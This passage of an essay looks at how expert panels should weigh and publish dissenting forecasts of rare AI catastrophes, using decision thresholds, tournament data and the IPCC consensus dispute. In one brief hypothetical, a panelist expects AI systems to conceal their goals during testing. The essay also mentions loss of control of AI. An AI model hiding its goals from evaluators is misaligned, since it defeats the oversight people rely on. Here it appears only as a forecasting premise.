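| 5% and 0.5% | 42 | 87 |
| 50% and 1% | 2 | 5 |

A dissenter who forecasts 0.5% against a consensus of 5% needs about twice as long a record as one who forecasts 5% against a consensus of 0.5%.

These numbers are averages, and chance can easily make the record misleading. If Ella gives 30% and the crowd gives 10% on each of 20 questions, the record favors her by at least 20 to 1 only if six or more events happen, which has a 58% chance if she is right. If she gives 5% and the crowd gives 0.5% on each of 42 questions, then even if she is right there is a 12% chance that none of the events happens and the record favors the crowd by 7 to 1.

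A few comparable questions would settle a disagreement as wide as 50% against 1%, but nobody can observe several independent AI catastrophes. Questions about AI in the next few years are easier to resolve, but many of them depend on the same progress. If they came in groups of four that always had the same answer, 80 questions would provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones. A good record in another field may not help either. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

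### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the XPT participants who were better at short-term forecasting gave different estimates of long-term risk. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

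This result gives no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried participants, but it does not prove that accuracy is irrelevant. With 169 participants, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation stronger than 0.15 in either direction about one time in twenty. Scores based on 38 questions also depend heavily on luck. If luck accounted for three quarters of the differences in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15, which could easily have gone undetected in the tournament.

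More XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

Karger and colleagues describe the problem as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-run questions have clear answers but may reveal little about existential risk, while answers to the most relevant questions may come too late to use. They recommend clusters of early warning signs that are each strongly related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another. Such a cluster would provide more evidence than four AI test scores that rise together. They also expect the most useful forecasters to be people who update well over short periods, since a warning even one to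 five years ahead could save many lives.

### When one forecast changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 50. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1/50, or 2%. Nine panelists put the probability at 1%, and Ella puts it at 50%. A panel that follows the median of these forecasts (1%) will wait, while one that follows the mean (5.9%) will act.

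Nobody has to choose between the median and the mean to make this decision. If a reader gives Ella's model of AI a credence of w, meaning a probability w that it is the right one, and otherwise trusts the majority's, the overall risk is:

50% × w + 1% × (1 − w)

This exceeds 2% when w is more than 1/49, or about 2%. The reader therefore only has to judge whether Ella's model has at least a one in fifty chance of being right. Other assumptions would require a different credence:

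| Situation | Act if the risk is above | Credence Ella's model needs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 2% |
| The precaution works only half the time | 4% | 6% |
| The loss is 10 instead of 50 | 10% | 18% |
| Ella says 5% instead of 50% | 2% | 25% |
| The loss is 200 instead of 50 | 0.5% | None |

In the last row, the majority's own 1% is enough reason to act, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

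A dissenter who expects less danger can also change the decision, but this takes much less credence when the precaution is expensive relative to the loss it prevents. If nine people say 50% and Ben says 1%, a reader would need to give Ben's model 98% credence before rejecting such a cheap precaution. If the loss prevented were only 2.1 times the precaution's cost, the precaution would be worthwhile only when the probability of the loss was above about 48%, and 5% credence in Ben's model would be enough to reject it.

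Investigating first may be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose a reader gives Ella's model a 3% credence. Acting costs 1, while waiting has an expected loss of about 1.2. If researchers could first find out whether her model is right, the reader would take the precaution only if it was, and the expected total would fall to about 0.5. The research would be worth almost half the price of the precaution, provided that the catastrophe couldn't happen in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

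In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used XPT forecasts to assess whether funders should speed up science, given that it may help people engineer deadly viruses. The domain experts' forecasts implied about 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters' did. This disagreement didn't change the answer, because even the experts' forecasts implied yearly deaths well below 0.15% of the population, the level at which the harm would outweigh the benefits of science.

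The disagreement about extinction did matter. Clancy estimated that the experts put the annual risk at 140 times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' forecasts should oppose faster science if they value humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is enormously higher. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters but reports results for both groups, so readers who disagree can still use the analysis.

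### Dissenters who exaggerate

People can abuse a rule that lets one forecast change a decision. Suppose the decision changes when the mean forecast exceeds 2%. If nine panelists say 1%, a tenth who wants attention or influence can change it by saying anything over 11%. A larger panel offers some protection. If 99 people say 1% and one says 100%, the mean is 1.99%, just too low to change the decision.

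A dissenter can also invent a larger disaster. Suppose Ella claims that the loss would be 5,000 instead of 50. A reader who gives her story even a one in 5,000 chance of being right would have to pay for the precaution. If readers accepted this reasoning, anyone could get money for any project by describing a terrible enough outcome without it.

The reader can give a bigger claim less credence than a smaller one. If Ella multiplies the loss she warns of by a hundred without new evidence, the reader may reasonably consider her story a hundred times less credible, or even less credible than that. But some true warnings concern enormous losses, and a reader who always discounts them in this way will never act on them.

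False alarms also do harm. Even if the panel's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, a precaution taken at a risk of 2% will turn out to be unnecessary 98% of the time. A list of disasters that never happened may persuade the public that the precautions were foolish, even though it doesn't prove that they were. If a fifth of people then ignore the next warning, so that the precaution prevents a loss of only 40, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.5%. Taking it would require a credence of 3% in Ella's model.

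The panel could winsorize the forecasts, but as with ESPAI, the choice of cap may decide the result. If the panel caps forecasts at ten times the median, Ella's 50% becomes 10%, the mean is 1.9%, and the panel waits. With a cap of twelve times the median, the mean is 2.1% and the panel acts. The panel should at least choose the cap before anyone has seen the forecasts. Restricting Ella to an equal share of the weight doesn't help, because her 10% share is already five times what her 50% forecast needs to make the panel act.

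A panel can weigh dissent better if it requires dissenters to give reasons and near-term predictions, which also help to tell persistence from stubbornness. People who only want attention can write a persuasive argument, but they risk embarrassment if they must name events that would show they were wrong. This requirement favors people with the time and skill to write, so the panel should offer help to dissenters who have relevant experience but little practice in forecasting.

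Dissenters who say the risk is negligible, such as Ben, should have to meet the same requirement, because they can exaggerate as easily as Ella. Ben might claim, for example, that a precaution would prevent AI from curing a major disease. If a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the precaution will sacrifice benefits worth 50, its expected cost rises from 1 to 3.5. The precaution is then worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is above 7%, so even the mean of 5.9% no longer justifies it.

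Asking only people who give warnings for their reasons could also strengthen an existing bias against warnings. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) suspected a "John Mercer effect", named after a researcher who warned in 1978 that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea levels by several meters. According to Hansen, people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. He also believed that scientists who played down the dangers had more success getting funding. This is one scientist's impression and may be wrong, but it fits the theory of reputational herding.

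### The case for leaving forecasts uncombined

The average of a panel's forecasts can be a date that no member expects. If half the members of a panel think AGI will arrive in 2029 and the other half think 2061, their average is 2045. A government that plans for 2045 will be 16 years late if the first group is right and 16 years early if the second is. It would do better to see both dates and look for measures that are useful in either case.

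The energy researcher David Keith argued against routinely averaging expert judgments in a 1996 essay, *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* He pointed out that the proportion of experts who hold a view is not the probability that it is correct, so a model doesn't deserve a 10% credence just because one panelist in ten relies on it.

*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation* similarly recommends that analysts work out the consequences of each judgment separately instead of combining them. Experts in that study sometimes differed considerably, and the researchers suggested that such differences may reveal separate schools of thought. Clancy's report shows the benefit of keeping judgments separate, because readers can see that only one of the two disagreements changes the decision.

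Separate forecasts also preserve views that a joint statement may omit. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of experts' opinions on two flame retardants, notes that expert elicitations often reveal a broader range of opinion than consensus documents do, including arguments that only one or a few people make.

Climate science offers a well-known example of what consensus can leave out. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) criticized that year's assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The paper argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that policymakers then became anchored on the published numbers. It argued that they also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that a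 consensus might exclude.

The IPCC's summary projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. According to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, this range left out rapid changes in the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which the models could not yet represent. The West Antarctic sheet alone contains enough ice to raise the sea by about five meters. The range was also narrower than the previous assessment's, with a lower upper end. A reader could have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried, even though they had not agreed on how to estimate the ice-sheet changes.

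Oppenheimer and colleagues compared this with earlier forecasts of damage to the ozone layer. From 1974, researchers based these forecasts on reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out other kinds of reactions, which most researchers discounted. In 1985, scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned out to explain it. Some scientists had worried about those reactions, but the assessments had generally played down this uncertainty.

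The criticism of the IPCC is disputed. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a published reply, called several of the critics' statements misleading and objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledged that the IPCC's summary mentioned a possible larger contribution from the ice sheets and that the full chapters explained the limitations. Their example therefore shows that readers may remember a range and forget the warning beside it, but it doesn't show that the IPCC concealed a minority view.

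There is also a good argument for combining forecasts, because officials who must make one decision from ten separate numbers may choose the number that supports what they already wanted to do. When forecasters differ mostly because of random errors, a panel can publish an average, as long as it also publishes the individual forecasts.

When the disagreement is between different models of AI, the panel can instead publish the credence at which the decision changes. Ella's panel might write:

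Nine of ten members put the risk near 1%, and eight of those nine rely mainly on the same report. The tenth puts it at 50% because she expects AI systems to conceal their goals during testing. The precaution is worth taking for anyone who gives her account more than about a 2% chance of being right.

An official can learn more from these four sentences than from either 1% or 5.9%. They show how many people hold each view, how far the majority's judgments depend on one source, and which argument the official has to assess. They also make it harder to choose a convenient number without admitting the assumptions behind it.

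### How two international reports describe disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains disagreements well but rarely shows how common each view is. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it, and it cites works on each side.

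However, the discussion gives no count of the experts on each side, so "some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a single dissenter among a hundred people. It also gives no probabilities for loss of control. Leaving these out prevents readers from anchoring on a doubtful estimate, but an official cannot tell whether the two sides' estimates are 1% and 2% or 1% and 50%.

The same report is more precise about the speed of AI progress, citing a pilot study that asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Readers can test a decision against both numbers, but they can't see how much people disagreed within each group. The report also describes four scenarios for 2030 as plausible, from stalled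 progress to AI that matches people at almost all mental work, without saying how likely each is.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reveals less about disagreements among the panel's members. The panel's mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements", but the report represents a "broad consensus", and a disclaimer adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The executive summary warns that AI could lead to catastrophic outcomes if safety measures fall too far behind its abilities, but it gives no probability and doesn't say whether any members objected to the warning or found it too weak.

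Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticized the panel for smoothing over differences to be expected among forty experts from many fields and regions. They asked it to publish what level of agreement counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, and to present competing views with the evidence for each. They also questioned why the report emphasized catastrophic risks over the harms of existing AI systems. A clear minority statement could therefore help both people who think the panel is too worried and people who think it isn't worried enough.

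Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it may seem. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the United Nations panel, and two of the first report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the panel. The reports are therefore not fully independent assessments, though this overlap is no reason to doubt anyone's integrity. The UN panel can still describe its disagreements better in its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027, according to the United Nations' announcement (2026).

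### A procedure for a panel

A panel that advises on a rare but serious risk from AI could follow these steps:

1. Decide whether to ask for forecasts at all. Granger Morgan, a specialist in engineering and public policy, warned in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that collecting expert judgments is no cheap substitute for research. If a study could answer the question in time, the panel should recommend the study.

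2. Define the question and the decision. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires a well-defined question whatever method a panel uses. ESPAI's 69-year gap between tasks and occupations shows why, and the panel should try at least two wordings on randomly chosen members. It should ask for the risk both with and without the precaution. These must be forecasts of what the precaution would cause, because governments may adopt it only when the danger is already high, which could make it look harmful. AI forecasters may be of limited help here, since Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones about a year ago.

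3. Recruit people who rely on different evidence. Practitioners cited in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommend at least six experts and see less benefit from each additional one beyond twelve. With an error correlation of 0.3, six people are worth about 2.4 independent forecasters and twelve are worth 2.8. But if one expert in ten holds a certain view, a random panel of twelve has a 28% chance of including nobody who does. The organizers should therefore look for informed dissenters in both directions, and tell readers that they did so, because the panel's mix of opinions will no longer represent the field's.

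4. Collect a first forecast from each member before anyone sees the others', as Estimize does. Members should also give their reasons and name the sources and people they relied on. So that nobody enters 50% to express ignorance, the form should offer "I don't know", an option that the experts on flame retardants missed.

5. Let the members discuss their reasons, collect a second forecast and keep both. The XPT and the 2023 debate suggest that months of argument may hardly change people's minds, so the organizers should not prolong the discussion until everyone agrees. It has still been useful if it shows which assumptions divide them.

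6. Group the forecasts by the models and sources behind them. If eight members took their number from the ninth, the panel should say so. It should then ask each group, however small, to write its own account. Grist quotes a suggestion by Oppenheimer and colleagues that competing teams of experts could write short reports on particular dangers, which would prevent the majority from editing the minority's argument.

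7. Ask every group for predictions about the next one to five years, and for how each result would change its long-run estimate. This applies equally to members who think the risk is negligible. The panel should choose events that are as independent of one another as possible, following Karger and colleagues, since it may need dozens of them to tell the groups apart.

8. Work out what each group's forecast implies for the decision, and how much credence the minority's model needs to change it. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends checking how sensitive the results are to the methods chosen. If the median and the mean lead to the same action, the panel can say that its disagreement doesn't matter for now. If they don't, it should explain why in the summary, where officials will see it.

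9. Publish the individual forecasts, the groups and their reasons, and set a date to repeat the exercise. Members could remain anonymous to the public so that they have less reason to protect their reputations, but the organizers should be able to link each person's forecasts over time. When the near-term predictions have answers, every group should state what it got wrong before it makes new ones.
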